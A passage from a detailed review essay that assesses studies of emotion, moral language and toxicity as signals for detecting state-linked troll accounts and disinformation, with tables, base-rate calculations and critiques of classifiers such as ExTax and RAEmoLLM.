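Emotion words were useless for identifying trolls across all tweets. Moral words did somewhat better but still missed most trolls. Emotion words improved more than any other list when calculated separately for each theme, and Ghanem and colleagues concluded that the themes made them useful. On that reading, trolls were no more emotional than other people overall, but their emotions varied with the subject in a recognisable way.

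The improvement may come partly or wholly from how much each account tweeted. The average troll account in the data had about 910 tweets and the average regular account about 21. Spread over seven themes, that is 130 tweets per theme for a troll and three for a regular user. With three tweets on a theme, or none, most emotion scores will be zero, and a classifier can learn to recognise those zeros without learning anything about fear or anger. This would also explain why lists that measure quite different things, including hedges, reporting verbs and emotions, all rose to between 0.85 and 0.87. Positive and negative words rose only to 0.64, so the number of tweets may not be the whole explanation. A fair test would give every account the same number of tweets.

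Grammar gave the clearest signal. The classifier used function words, parts of speech and sentence structure to detect writers whose first language was not English, and scored 0.91 with these features alone. Adding all the other features, including emotion, raised the score by 0.03. Judging by the full classifier's scores, about nine in ten of the accounts it flagged were trolls. If its error rates held on a platform where trolls made up 0.5% of accounts, around 70–75% of the accounts it flagged would still be trolls. But an operator who has a language model write fluent English removes the grammatical traces the classifier mostly relied on.

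Ghanem and colleagues also found that fear was among the top two emotions in the troll tweets they labelled "Black People" and "Islam and War", and was less common in those labelled "Supporting Trump". This may reflect the subject as much as the operators' intentions, because almost any discussion of war contains words that a word list counts as fear.

Other researchers used the same tweets for different purposes. *Russian trolls speaking Russian* (2020) tabulates earlier work, including a search for linguistic markers of deception in 1.2 million tweets by 1,148 of the agency's accounts, and a project that trained detectors and ran them on accounts that were still active. The classifier in *Mapping the Russian Internet Troll Network on Twitter using a Predictive Model* sorts troll accounts by role, such as imitating a news feed. Its labels agreed with a published classification for 90.7%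 of the tweets, but it would not help decide whether an account was a troll, because it was built to sort accounts already known to be trolls. Feehan's dissertation has a similar problem.

### Emotion and retweets within the operation

Feehan's dissertation at the University of Maryland contains three studies of the agency's English tweets. In Study 1, Feehan examined which language drew retweets. The study relies on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgement rests on a few basic concerns, and uses language models trained to recognise five of them in text (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). Software based on the NRC list scored the tweets for seven emotions. Feehan also counted uses of 96 partisan terms, including "Obamacare" and "deep state".

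The main regressions cover 1,765,496 tweets in which the software found some emotion. They predict the logarithm of a tweet's retweet count and show how much of the variation each kind of language explains.

| What the regression uses | Variation in retweets explained |
|---|---|
| Follower count only | 9.5% |
| Followers and emotions | 9.8% |
| Followers and moral foundations | 11.2% |
| Followers, emotions and moral foundations | 11.6% |
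| All of these and the number of partisan terms | 11.9% |

Emotion added 0.3 percentage points to what follower count explained, and moral language added 1.7. Neither is large.

Angrier tweets tended to get fewer retweets. A tweet's anger score is the share of its emotional associations that are angry, and an increase from 0 to 1 was associated with a change in retweets (plus one) by a factor of about 0.77. For the same increase in the fairness score, the factor was about 1.28. The dissertation's abstract doesn't match its regression tables. According to the abstract, authority and care had the strongest effects and anger and fear added smaller ones, but in the tables fairness and loyalty have the strongest effects and the coefficient for anger is negative throughout.

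Follower counts explain more of the negative coefficient on anger than its overlap with moral language does. Angrier tweets tended to come from accounts with more followers, which get more retweets anyway, and the simple correlation between anger and retweets is slightly positive. It turns negative when the regression compares accounts of similar size. Feehan suggests that anger overlaps with moral language, so that only a less appealing kind of anger remains once the regression accounts for moral grievance. That cannot be the main reason, because the coefficient was already −0.38 before moral language entered the regression and only fell to −0.43 afterwards.

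Study 1 compares the agency's tweets only with one another, which limits its use for detection. It suggests that the agency's staff had little to gain from angrier wording, at least as a word list measures anger, but it cannot show whether their tweets were angrier than those of the Americans they tweeted among.

### Sorting Russian tweets into American categories

For Studies 2 and 3, Feehan used tweets from three groups of Americans, which were members of Congress, politically engaged users (who followed at least five political accounts) and random users. The tweets from the last two groups came from an archive published by Alizadeh and colleagues, who had trained classifiers to separate trolls from such users. Feehan instead trained classifiers to separate the three American groups from one another, then applied them to the Russian tweets to see which group those tweets most resembled.

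In Study 2, Feehan trained classifiers to label single tweets, using 9.3 million tweets split equally among random users, politicians and engaged users, so guessing would be right a third of the time. A classifier that used emotions, moral foundations and partisan terms was right 51% of the time. It correctly identified 80% of the random users' tweets and 62% of the politicians', but only 10% of the engaged users'. Removing the partisan terms reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point.

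A competing classifier, which used no theory of rhetoric, took the 10,000 most frequent words in the training tweets and weighted each by how distinctive it was (a method called TF-IDF). It was 67% accurate. The words it relied on most were about public affairs, such as "veterans", "budget" and "communities", and few were partisan slogans. Individual words evidently contain information about who is writing that scores for emotion and morality leave out.

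The rhetorical classifier labelled 57% of the Russian tweets random, 31% politician and 12% engaged, while the word-based one labelled 46% random, 5% politician and 49% engaged. Feehan stresses that both found most Russian tweets resembled those of people outside politics. But the share that resembled politicians' tweets depended heavily on which features the classifier used.

The rhetorical classifier gave the politician label to 31% of the agency's tweets. Its reported precision and recall imply that it gave the same label to about 20% of the tweets by engaged and random American users, so the agency's tweets received it about one and a half times as often. This difference is real, but it barely changes the odds that a given tweet came from the agency. It also cannot be attributed to emotion, since moral scores mattered most in this classifier.

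The overlap with domestic speech is clearer in the use of partisan terms. At least one such term appeared in 14.7% of politicians' tweets, 12.1% of the agency's, 9.4% of engaged users' and 2.9% of random users'. A rule that flagged every tweet containing a partisan term would catch about one in eight of the agency's tweets and a larger share of those from Congress.

In Study 3, which classifies whole accounts, Feehan calculated the share of each account's tweets that expressed each emotion and each moral concern, and the average number of partisan terms. Trained on 11,641 American accounts, the rhetorical classifier correctly labeled 78% of held-out accounts, and the word-based one 83%. Labeling every account random would have been correct about half the time. Feehan then ran both classifiers on 3,168 Russian accounts. The table compares the results with the labels that the same kinds of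 classifier gave American test accounts. The American figures are calculated from a confusion matrix for the rhetorical classifier, and from reported precision and recall for the word-based one.

| Accounts and classifier | Labelled politician | Labelled engaged | Labelled random |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, rhetorical | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| Russian, rhetorical | 2% | 43% | 56% |
| American, word-based | 5% | 48% | 46% |
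| Russian, word-based | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The Russian accounts divide by rhetoric in almost the same way a sample of Americans would. Feehan reads this as evidence that the agency's staff imitated ordinary and moderately engaged citizens. The similarity fits the idea of camouflage, but it would also appear if the measures captured nothing specific to the agency.

The word-based classifier found a bigger difference, but some of it comes from the dates of the tweets. The politicians' tweets run to 2020, while the agency's stop in 2018, before the pandemic. "Covid-19" and "coronavirus" were among the words with the most weight in this classifier, so it distinguished the Russian accounts from politicians partly by date rather than style.

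### A score no better than guessing

Feehan next tested whether the rhetorical classifier could serve as a detector. The classifier gives each account three probabilities, one for each American group. The "political-style score" adds the probabilities of politician and engaged user, and the "random-style score" is the probability of random user. Feehan set thresholds on each score that would catch 70%, 80% or 90% of the Russian accounts, counted how many American accounts passed the same thresholds, and calculated the PPV assuming that Russian accounts make up 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of all accounts.

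The political-style score's positive predictive value stayed below 1% at the two lower base rates and was about 1% at the highest. Feehan concludes that classifiers based on content alone cannot support enforcement even when they are reasonably accurate, in large part because Russian accounts are rare.

Suppose that 1% of a platform's accounts are Russian and the platform flags 70% of all accounts at random. It would catch 70% of the Russian accounts and 70% of the American ones, so 1% of the flagged accounts would be Russian, a PPV of 1%. A useful score must have a PPV above 1%. The detector in the first section's example would have a PPV of about 14% at the same base rate, so the low base rate is not the main problem.

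| Rule that catches 70% of Russian accounts | Politicians flagged | Engaged users flagged | Random users flagged | All Americans flagged | PPV at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political-style score | 100% | 95% | about 51% | 73% | 0.96% |
| Random-style score | 3% | 38% | 84% | 59% | 1.2% |
| Lottery | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1.0% |

The political-style score flagged a larger share of Americans than of Russians, so a flag slightly lowered the odds that an account was Russian. The random-style score did slightly better than random guessing. When the target rose to catching 80% and 90% of Russian accounts, it also flagged 70% and 83% of Americans, respectively, which was even closer to guessing.

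The two scores always add up to 1, so they are a single measure. Both are nearly uninformative because the classifier was never trained to tell Russians from Americans. Its 78% accuracy was for telling different kinds of Americans apart, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier can detect a foreign operation.

The political-style score flagged 70% of the agency's accounts and about half of the random users, so it would be slightly useful on a platform of only random users. The random-style score flagged 70% of the agency's accounts and 38% of engaged users, so it would be a weak signal in a community of political enthusiasts. The agency's accounts seem to be more political than random users and less political than engaged ones. A threshold on this score can select only one end of the scale, and the agency's accounts are mostly in the middle. The result also depends on Feehan's American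 sample, in which 44% of accounts are politically engaged.

### What follows for emotion features

Feehan shows that this score would be a very poor basis for removing accounts. At the threshold that caught 70% of the Russian accounts, it flagged every politician in the test sample. The dissertation does not rule out other classifiers based on content. Alizadeh and colleagues, who trained on trolls directly, reported good results, as did Ghanem and colleagues. Both studies tested troll detection itself, though under easier conditions than a live platform.

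Feehan's dissertation does not measure how much emotion contributes, because Feehan ran the classifiers with and without partisan terms but never without emotions or with emotions alone. Trust was the most important emotion for telling American accounts apart from one another, behind the authority score and the number of partisan terms, but the ranking could be quite different for telling Americans from Russians. In the one direct comparison, the agency's accounts used slightly less language of fairness and loyalty than American users and somewhat more language of sanctity and disgust. Disgust is therefore a more promising signal than anger, though a small average difference between groups may not make a useful detector.

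A direct test would train two classifiers, one with emotion features and one without, on the agency's accounts and on Americans who tweeted about the same subjects in the same months, with a similar number of tweets for each account. Both would then be tested on accounts and months excluded from training. The difference in their results would show how much the emotion features contribute, and the measured error rates could be used to calculate PPV. The data exist, since Feehan used the American users that Alizadeh and colleagues had collected. Even a clear gain would apply only to one operation whose staff wrote their own posts. Feehan notes that the rhetorical patterns may change when operators rely on language models, and recommends testing whether they do.

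Feehan recommends using rhetorical measures for offline analysis and to help investigators decide which accounts to examine first, but basing enforcement on other evidence, such as links to known operations, coordinated posting, reuse of material across platforms and signs of shared technical infrastructure. Feehan also argues that restrictions based on content are especially hard to justify under the US Constitution, which protects a citizen's right to receive information as well as to speak.

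The advice against enforcement is sound, and so is offline analysis, where an error does not cause anyone to lose an account. Triage is more doubtful, because it requires a score that ranks operation accounts above others, and the political-style score ranks them slightly below. An investigator who worked down its list would start with members of Congress. Adding such a score to stronger signals would not help either, because it multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an operation by about 1.

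## Emotional tone across state campaigns on Twitter

The Internet Research Agency was one of many state-linked operations in Twitter's archive. Studies that compare these campaigns report large differences in emotional tone, so a detector trained on the tone of Russian tweets may not recognize Iranian or Chinese ones.

### Angry Russian tweets and cheerful Chinese ones

In *The Language of Influence*, Shafin and Ahmed (2025) analysed 2 million English tweets, with 500,000 from Chinese accounts, 500,000 from Russian accounts and 500,000 from each of two sets of Iranian accounts, dated 2018 and 2019. They measured emotion and hate speech with TweetNLP, a collection of classifiers for social media text, and toxicity with Perspective API, a Google service that scores how abusive a text is.

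| Share of English tweets | China | Iran (2019) | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 7.7% | 40.1% | 57.4% |
| Sadness | 7.9% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Joy | 68.1% | 22.6% | 17.4% |
| Optimism | 16.3% | 26.9% | 14.2% |
| Hate speech (TweetNLP) | 1.7% | 8.2% | 17.8% |
| Toxic (Perspective) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 10.7% |

Russian tweets were mostly angry, Iranian tweets were mixed and Chinese tweets were mostly positive. Shafin and Ahmed did not compare them with tweets from ordinary users, so their table cannot show whether any of these figures is unusual. If 30% of ordinary tweets on the same subjects were angry, an anger flag would multiply the odds that a tweet was Russian by about 1.9 and the odds that it was Chinese by about 0.26. A detector tuned to anger would then treat the Chinese tweets as safer than average.

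The percentages are rough. The four emotions add up to 100% in each country, so every tweet was assigned one of them, even if it was neutral. Shafin and Ahmed's separate sentiment analysis found much neutral language in the Chinese tweets, so some of the 68% labelled joy is probably neutral text. The last two rows of the table also conflict. Hate speech is usually a narrower category than toxicity, yet TweetNLP found more hate speech in every country than Perspective found toxicity. At least one of the tools must be measuring something other than its stated category, and Shafin and Ahmed did not systematically analyze the errors.

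Some of the tweets may not belong to the operations. Twitter released each account's entire history, and Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) point out in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* that a hijacked account may have joined a campaign long after its first post. A previous owner's cheerful tweets would then count towards the sponsor's tone.

Tone can also change. The Chinese data end in 2019. In February 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, described a network it judged very likely to be Chinese (FDD, 2026). Its accounts portrayed Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, as corrupt and militaristic, and the Philippine president as illegitimate. A detector that looked for the praise in the earlier data would miss these attacks.

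An operation can serve a state without praising it much. In *Cross-National Information Attacks*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched 112 million comments on a South Korean news site for accounts resembling 70 known trolls. They found 23,998, which they linked to a neighbouring state they chose not to name. On average, 57% of a suspected troll's comments condemned Korea and only 1.1% praised the neighbouring state. Other users condemned Korea in an average of 18% of their comments. The definition of a troll comment included condemning Korea, which inflates the 57%, but it also included praising the neighbouring state, which was still rare.

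### How common toxic posts are

In a second paper, *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025), Shafin and Ahmed scored 56.4 million posts by 42,405 accounts, which Twitter had linked to 18 countries and regions. They counted a post as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5 out of 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity or threat. Only 1.53% of the posts were toxic by this measure. The rate was 5.28% for Russia, 5.24% for Mexico, 2.38% for Iran, 1.81% for China and 0.35% for Saudi Arabia. A detector that flagged toxic posts would miss about 95% of the Russian posts and more than 99% of the Saudi ones. Saudi accounts wrote 39% of all the posts, and without them the overall rate would be about 2.3%.

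A third of the accounts posted something toxic at least once, but this figure depends heavily on how much each account posted. Cuban accounts averaged about 9,100 posts, and 82% of these accounts had at least one toxic post. Chinese accounts averaged about 720 posts, and only 18% of these accounts had one, although their posts were more likely to be toxic than those from Cuban accounts.

The Russian rate here is half the 10.7% in the English sample, even though both studies used Perspective on tweets from Twitter's archive. The second study covered every language that Perspective supports, and Perspective is known to rate some languages, such as German, as more toxic than others. It does not support Persian, so the Iranian figure leaves out posts in Iran's main language. Comparisons between countries therefore partly reflect which languages were scored.

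To check Perspective, Shafin and Ahmed had two people label 500 English posts, half of which the service had marked as toxic. The two agreed with it on 89.7% and 92.8% of the posts. That is good agreement for a balanced sample, but Perspective marked most of the archive as non-toxic, so even a small error rate among those posts could matter. If one in twenty of them were really toxic, the true rate in the archive would be above 6%, not 1.5%, and the overall agreement figures do not rule this out.

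Toxic posts averaged 20.63 likes, reposts and replies, and other posts averaged 3.46. Most of that gap comes from Russian accounts, which wrote a fifth of the toxic posts but only 6% of the others and had far larger audiences than the other operations. Their toxic posts had an average engagement of 86.08, about three times the 27.88 for their other posts. Without the Russian accounts, the averages are about 3.7 for toxic posts and 2.0 for other posts. In Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Catalonia, toxic posts had less engagement than other posts. None of these comparisons controls for follower counts.

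### Hostile posts that are not hate speech

Toxicity and hate scores barely distinguish an insult to a senator from an insult to an ethnic group. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) separated the two in seven state campaigns totaling 25.08 million tweets. Its two-step analysis started from tweets that contained hostile cues and mentioned a likely target.

Ferrara first used a language model to classify whether tweets were hostile or divisive towards some group, asking a permissive and a strict version of the question and counting a tweet only if both answers were yes. Of 40,464 pairs of tweet and target, 5,457 passed. The model then recorded details of each hostile post, including its target, narrative, emotion and any dehumanising language. A fixed rule sorted the posts by target. Attacks on Muslims or immigrants as people counted as identity-based hate, attacks on a party or politician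 as partisan, and attacks on a government or its foreign policy as geopolitical. Attacks on the Islamic State group counted as geopolitical unless they also attacked Muslims.

The rule classified 50.1% of the hostile posts as identity-based, 30.4% as partisan and 19.5% as invective against states. Reporting all 5,457 as hate would therefore overstate hate about twofold. When Ferrara moved the boundary of the identity category as far as seemed defensible in each direction, the overstatement ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 times. Under a stricter definition, which also requires the post to dehumanise its target or incite harm, 18.7% of the hostile posts count as hate. Ferrara notes that some partisan insults contain coded attacks on ethnic or religious groups, which would make 50.1% an underestimate.

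| Campaign | Hostile posts: identity-based | Partisan | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, anti-Muslim | 68.0% | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Russia, Internet Research Agency | 60.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% |
| Iran, first campaign | 32.0% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Iran, second campaign | 29.5% | 19.6% | 50.9% |
| Venezuela, in Spanish | 3.9% | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| Venezuela, in English | 22.5% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| Bengali-language campaign | 48.4% | 48.4% | 3.2% |

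The last row is based on a few dozen posts from 11 accounts. In the Spanish-language Venezuelan campaign, nearly all the hostility was partisan. A detector tuned to detect hate would either miss that campaign or, if it mistook partisan insults for hate, also flag other Venezuelans who insulted politicians.

In their hostile tweets, the campaigns differed much more in whom they attacked than in how they sounded. Ferrara measured the differences with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no difference between campaigns) to 1 (complete separation). It was 0.51 for the target, 0.09 for the intensity of the hostility, and also low for emotion. These results are compatible with those of Shafin and Ahmed, who compared all the tweets in their samples, because campaigns can differ greatly in how often they are angry and still sound alike when they are. However, Ferrara's emotion labels are weak, since the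 model's anger labels barely matched the NRC word list and its disgust labels did not match at all.

Tone also varied within a single operation. Ferrara ran the first step on Internet Research Agency tweets that other researchers had sorted by account role. Among tweets preselected for hostile cues, the model classified as hostile 5.4% to 16.7% of those from the four provocateur roles, 1.1% of those from accounts that imitated news feeds, and none of the 14 from accounts that posted advertisements.

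People disagree about where hostility begins. Ferrara had three experts label 102 posts selected because they were hard to judge. The experts were unanimous on 63%, so any two of them agreed on about three-quarters of the posts on average. But each expert flagged only 30 to 42 posts, and two people flagging at random at those rates would agree on more than half of the posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was between 0.37 and 0.50 for the three pairs of experts.

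These low figures apply to borderline posts. On 100 posts drawn at random, the first step agreed with a human labeller at a kappa of 0.82, so it recognises ordinary hostility well. The rule in the second step agreed less closely with an expert who sorted 110 posts by type, at a kappa of 0.52. Even the best of 19 models that Ferrara tried on the borderline posts had a kappa of only 0.60 against the experts' majority verdict, and some of the newest did worst because they seldom called a borderline post hostile. A reported hate rate therefore depends on which people or model decided what counted as hostile.

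### Ordinary users on the same subjects

Ferrara's paper and both of Shafin and Ahmed's report no rates for ordinary users. Simchon, Brady and Van Bavel (2022) include ordinary users for comparison in *Troll and divide*. They built a list of 205 words, such as "corruption", "terrorists" and "stupid", typical of tweets that circulate mainly within one political side, and measured what share of a tweet's words were on the list.

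| English tweets from | Operation | Americans | Gap (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian accounts, against random Americans | 2.37% | 1.47% | 0.17 |
| Iranian accounts, against random Americans | 2.15% | 1.46% | 0.13 |
| Venezuelan accounts, against random Americans | 1.80% | 1.45% | 0.07 |
| Political Russian accounts, against Americans using their hashtags | 5.16% | 2.91% | 0.30 |

Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. All three operations used more polarised language than Americans did, but the scores overlapped heavily. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.30 would mean that a random Russian tweet outscored a random American one 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The hashtags included #sports and #NowPlaying, so some of the American tweets may not have been political. Averaging scores over an account's whole history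 might separate the two groups better, but Simchon and colleagues compared only individual tweets.

Russian accounts differed from random Americans more in subject matter than in emotion. Simchon and colleagues divided a list of polarised words into groups and found that Russian accounts used about five times as many words that name political issues, such as "socialism", but only about a third more hostile words, such as "kill" and "cheaters". Over time, polarised language became more common in the Russian and Venezuelan tweets and less common in the Iranian ones. However, Shafin and Ahmed found about 13% more toxic tweets in the 2019 Iranian set than in the 2018 one, so the direction of change depends on the measure.

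The engagement results also look different with a comparison group. In Simchon and colleagues' data, each polarised word was associated with 72% more retweets for the Russian accounts (61% after controlling for followers) and 39% more for politically engaged Americans (without that control). The association held for politically engaged accounts, whether Russian or American, but was not statistically significant in a random sample of Americans.

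On some subjects, even ordinary users score high for emotion. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, searched 4.5 million tweets from late 2023 for accounts that retweeted the same sources or repeated the same wording far more than chance would explain. They found 11 groups with 541 accounts in total. The median user outside these groups had a fear score of 0.61 out of 1, so a campaign with that score would look alarmist in isolation but be typical of the conversation. Three groups were clearly more toxic than other users, while several had lower median toxicity. Toxicity, emotion and the spread of misleading claims were uncorrelated. A filter had already removed racist and derogatory keywords, which probably narrowed the differences in toxicity.

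Only one of the 11 groups was significantly angrier than other users. Its members had copied and pasted an appeal for a ceasefire from the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation that ran the campaign under its own name. Using anger to detect influence operations on this subject would therefore have flagged a campaign that was run openly. One much smaller group scored just as high on anger but had too few members for a reliable result.

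Researchers can now compare the emotional tone of many more state campaigns with that of other accounts discussing the same topics. Seckin and colleagues collected 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates as 26 state campaigns. The match is imperfect. For the median campaign, the comparison posts contain only 31% of the operation's hashtags, and a popular hashtag can bring in spammers, who are then counted as legitimate users. Even so, scoring both sets of posts with the same emotion classifier would show how much more often an operation's posts express anger than the comparison posts do.

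*Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026), also by Ferrara, compared five of the seven campaigns with matched ordinary users. The operation accounts coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than those users, and their language had moved away from the troll style of 2016. Moral contagion did not replicate in any of the seven campaigns, and a deliberately meaningless measure predicted engagement just as well, much as the letters X, Y and Z did for Burton and colleagues. Ferrara found that these operations followed scripts and hardly adjusted to their audience's reactions. Operators who used language models to adjust their posts in response to feedback could look quite different.

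## Disinformation classifiers that use emotion features

The studies of state campaigns measured emotion in tweets that Twitter had already attributed to those campaigns. Other researchers represent a text's emotional appeals as numbers and train a classifier to recognise disinformation from these numbers and the text itself. *ExTax* (2026), by Luo, Yang and colleagues, describes a system of this kind that also looks for persuasion techniques and the roles a text gives to people, such as aggressor or victim.

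### How ExTax turns a post into 17 numbers

Four commercial language models read each training text and answer yes or no for 17 categories. Five are emotional appeals (fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness), six are persuasion strategies such as attacking a reputation, and six are narrative roles. The emotion categories concern the writer's purpose, so a model should answer yes for fear if it finds "language designed to make readers feel scared or threatened". It must answer no when unsure and give a one-sentence reason for every yes.

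The votes then become training targets. If p is the share of the four models that answered yes,

target = p × (1 − 0.19 × H) + 0.5 × 0.19 × H

H is the entropy of the vote, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when all four models agree and 1 when they split evenly. Three yes votes out of four give a target of 0.71 instead of 0.75, so the classifier learns slightly less from doubtful labels.

Luo and colleagues next train a small network on top of RoBERTa-large, an older language model, to predict the 17 targets from the text alone. Another network combines those predictions with RoBERTa's representation of the text and classifies the text as disinformation or not. Once trained, ExTax can classify a new post without the four commercial models.

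The definition of hope mentions "unverified cures", so a model's hope label may already include a judgement that a post's medical claim is doubtful. Any gain from that label would partly reflect the model's medical knowledge.

### What "disinformation" means in the data

Luo and colleagues took their five datasets from *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025), which had a language model list a text's persuasion strategies before judging whether the text was disinformation. The datasets use the label "disinformation" in different senses.

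| Dataset | Texts | Meaning of the label | Use in ExTax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | COVID-19 articles and posts | False health claim | Training and testing |
| ECTF | COVID-19 tweets | Fake tweet | Training and testing |
| ISOT | News articles | Published by an unreliable outlet | Testing |
| MultiDis | Articles on eight disputed subjects | Experts judged it misleading and meant to cause harm or make money | Testing |
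| EUDisinfo | Articles from 2024 onwards | An EU project listed it as pro-Kremlin disinformation | Testing |

None of these labels shows whether the text came from a covert operation. EUDisinfo comes closest, but a pro-Kremlin article can appear on a state broadcaster's website or come from a sincere sympathiser. The EU project also links each misleading article to credible sources that rebut it, so many of the "credible" articles in EUDisinfo are probably rebuttals. A classifier could score well by recognising rebuttals, which would be little help in finding propaganda on a platform.

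People almost certainly wrote the texts in CoAID, ECTF and ISOT, which date from 2021 or earlier. Language models may have written some of the newer articles in MultiDis and EUDisinfo, but the labels do not record whether an article is AI-written. ExTax's scores therefore do not measure how well it detects AI-written disinformation, although Luo and colleagues cite the spread of such material as a reason for building it.

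### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar sources

Luo and colleagues compared ExTax with seven other detectors. The table shows the four most useful for judging the emotion labels, with scores in macro-F1. Their rebuilt version of DRES uses word frequencies, RoBERTa-large uses the text without added labels, PCoT uses persuasion strategies, and RAEmoLLM, described below, chooses worked examples partly by their emotion.

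| Detector | All texts | Posts | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRES | 0.729 | 0.945 | 0.619 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.814 | 0.927 | 0.758 |
| PCoT | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.844 |
| RAEmoLLM | 0.826 | 0.863 | 0.798 |
| ExTax | 0.846 | 0.955 | 0.797 |

ExTax had the best overall score. Luo and colleagues describe it as the runner-up on articles, but three detectors in their results scored higher there, the third being FACTUAL at 0.803. PCoT, which doesn't use separate emotion labels, led on articles by almost five points.

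The gap between ExTax's scores on posts and articles, which Luo and colleagues present as a difference of genre, is also a difference between familiar and unfamiliar sources. Every test post came from CoAID or ECTF, the two datasets that supplied the training texts. The articles came from CoAID and three datasets not used in training. The 0.955 on posts therefore describes performance on new posts from those two COVID-19 datasets, and the 0.797 on articles is a better guide to performance elsewhere.

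One argument for emotion features is that they carry over to new subjects better than vocabulary does. Learning the word "hydroxychloroquine" doesn't help a detector with an article about NATO, but an appeal to fear can occur in articles on either subject. The scores support this, since DRES fell by 33 points between posts and articles and ExTax by only 16. But RoBERTa-large, which had no emotion labels, fell by 17, so most of the advantage over word counts seems to come from using a pretrained language model.

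Fake news detectors often perform much worse on articles from a different dataset. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) trained a detector called SheepDog on articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Its macro-F1 was 89.9% on newer articles from the same dataset and 66.3% on LUN, another collection of mainly political news.

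### What the emotion labels add

To measure directly how much the five emotion labels contribute, researchers would remove them, keep the other twelve labels and test again. Luo and colleagues did not run that ablation, but they did run one that adds parts of the architecture one at a time. Each row below includes the parts in the rows above it, except that the last three rows are alternatives to one another. The last column gives the multiplier, recall divided by the false-positive rate.

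| Version | Macro-F1 | Recall | False-positive rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa and a simple classifier | 0.779 | 59.5% | 6.9% | 8.7 |
| + attention to the 17 labels | 0.790 | 60.4% | 5.9% | 10.3 |
| + learned weighting of words | 0.797 | 67.9% | 10.3% | 6.6 |
| + labels pooled from four models | 0.814 | 71.3% | 10.0% | 7.1 |
| + one adjustable vector | 0.754 | 51.7% | 4.5% | 11.5 |
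| + two adjustable vectors | 0.864 | 75.1% | 4.8% | 15.6 |
| + three adjustable vectors (full ExTax) | 0.842 | 80.6% | 11.8% | 6.8 |

Adding the 17 labels to the text, as in the second row, raises macro-F1 by about one point. This is the closest the results come to measuring the labels' value, and only five of the 17 labels cover emotion. This gain also comes from a single training run, and the full system's score varied by about a point between runs. Changing the number of adjustable vectors, a design detail not specific to emotion, moved the score by as much as 11 points.

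Another test by Luo and colleagues suggests that the labels matter little. They trained ExTax on the answers of one commercial model at a time. The network learned GPT-5 mini's answers best (F1 of 0.50) and Grok's worst (0.26), yet the version trained on Grok's answers detected disinformation slightly better (0.838 against 0.826). If the labels contributed much to detection, learning them twice as well should have improved it.

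The table also shows why macro-F1 is a poor guide to how well a classifier would work on a platform. The full system catches many more disinformation texts than plain RoBERTa, but it wrongly flags 11.8% of credible ones instead of 6.9%. If 0.5% of a platform's texts were disinformation, about 3.3% of the texts flagged by the full system would be disinformation, compared with about 4.2% for plain RoBERTa. Luo and colleagues could reduce the false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but the system would then catch less disinformation. These figures therefore do not prove that RoBERTa is the better detector, but they show that a system can have a higher macro-F1 on a test set where disinformation is common and still be less precise on a platform where it is rare.

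Emotion features gave mixed results in *RAEmoLLM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which gives a language model a few labelled examples from other subjects and asks it to judge a new text. With the model Mistral-7b and a collection of general and celebrity news, random examples gave an F1 of 0.689. Adding an explicit sentiment score to each text lowered this to 0.599, and it also lowered the scores on a collection of rumours and another of conspiracy theories. Choosing examples that resembled the new text emotionally, instead of at random, raised F1 on the news collection to 0.740. Liu and colleagues measured this resemblance with 4,096 numbers taken from inside an emotion-trained language model. Those numbers can also reflect a text's subject and style, so the gain may not come from emotion alone.

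Liu and colleagues found more anger in the fake news of that collection, with an average intensity of 0.41 against 0.36 for real news. This difference of about 0.6 standard deviations is twice the largest gap in polarised language that Simchon and colleagues found between state accounts and ordinary Americans. But crowd workers wrote about half of the fake articles for a research project by inventing false versions of real ones, so some of the anger may reflect what the workers thought fake news sounds like. In the rumour collection, sadness did not differ reliably between rumours and other tweets.

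*Emotion-aware Dual Cross-Attentive Neural Network with Label Fusion for Stance Detection* (2025) does isolate emotion in an ablation, though for the related task of deciding whether a reply supports, denies or questions a rumour. Including the emotion feature improved accuracy by 0.45 points and F1 by 2.67 points. For health misinformation, Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation*, report that psychological and rhetorical features, including sentiment, exclamation marks and words such as "urgent", added to what the text alone provided. Earlier classifiers using ordinary word representations had already reached 98–99% accuracy on one of their three datasets, so that dataset leaves hardly any room for emotion to help and shows little about harder cases.

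Emotion features produce small gains partly because a classifier that reads the whole text already has access to its tone. A separate fear score mostly repeats that information.

### A detector built around emotional manipulation

*A bi-level multi-modal fake generative news detection approach* (Zhang, Shi and Cui, 2025) presents a detector designed specifically for AI-generated fake news. Such news tends to be logically complete and to combine several media, so detectors that look for mismatches in meaning, such as between a text and its picture, have less to find. Zhang and colleagues instead start from what they take to be the content's purpose, which is to arouse and manipulate emotion.

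The EmoDect system has a language model write the comments that the public might leave on each part of a post. It then checks whether the emotions agree across the parts of the post, across the comments on those parts, and between each part and its own comments. Finally, it compares the combined emotion of the post with that of the comments. Generating the comments is meant to avoid differences between regions and countries in how real audiences react.

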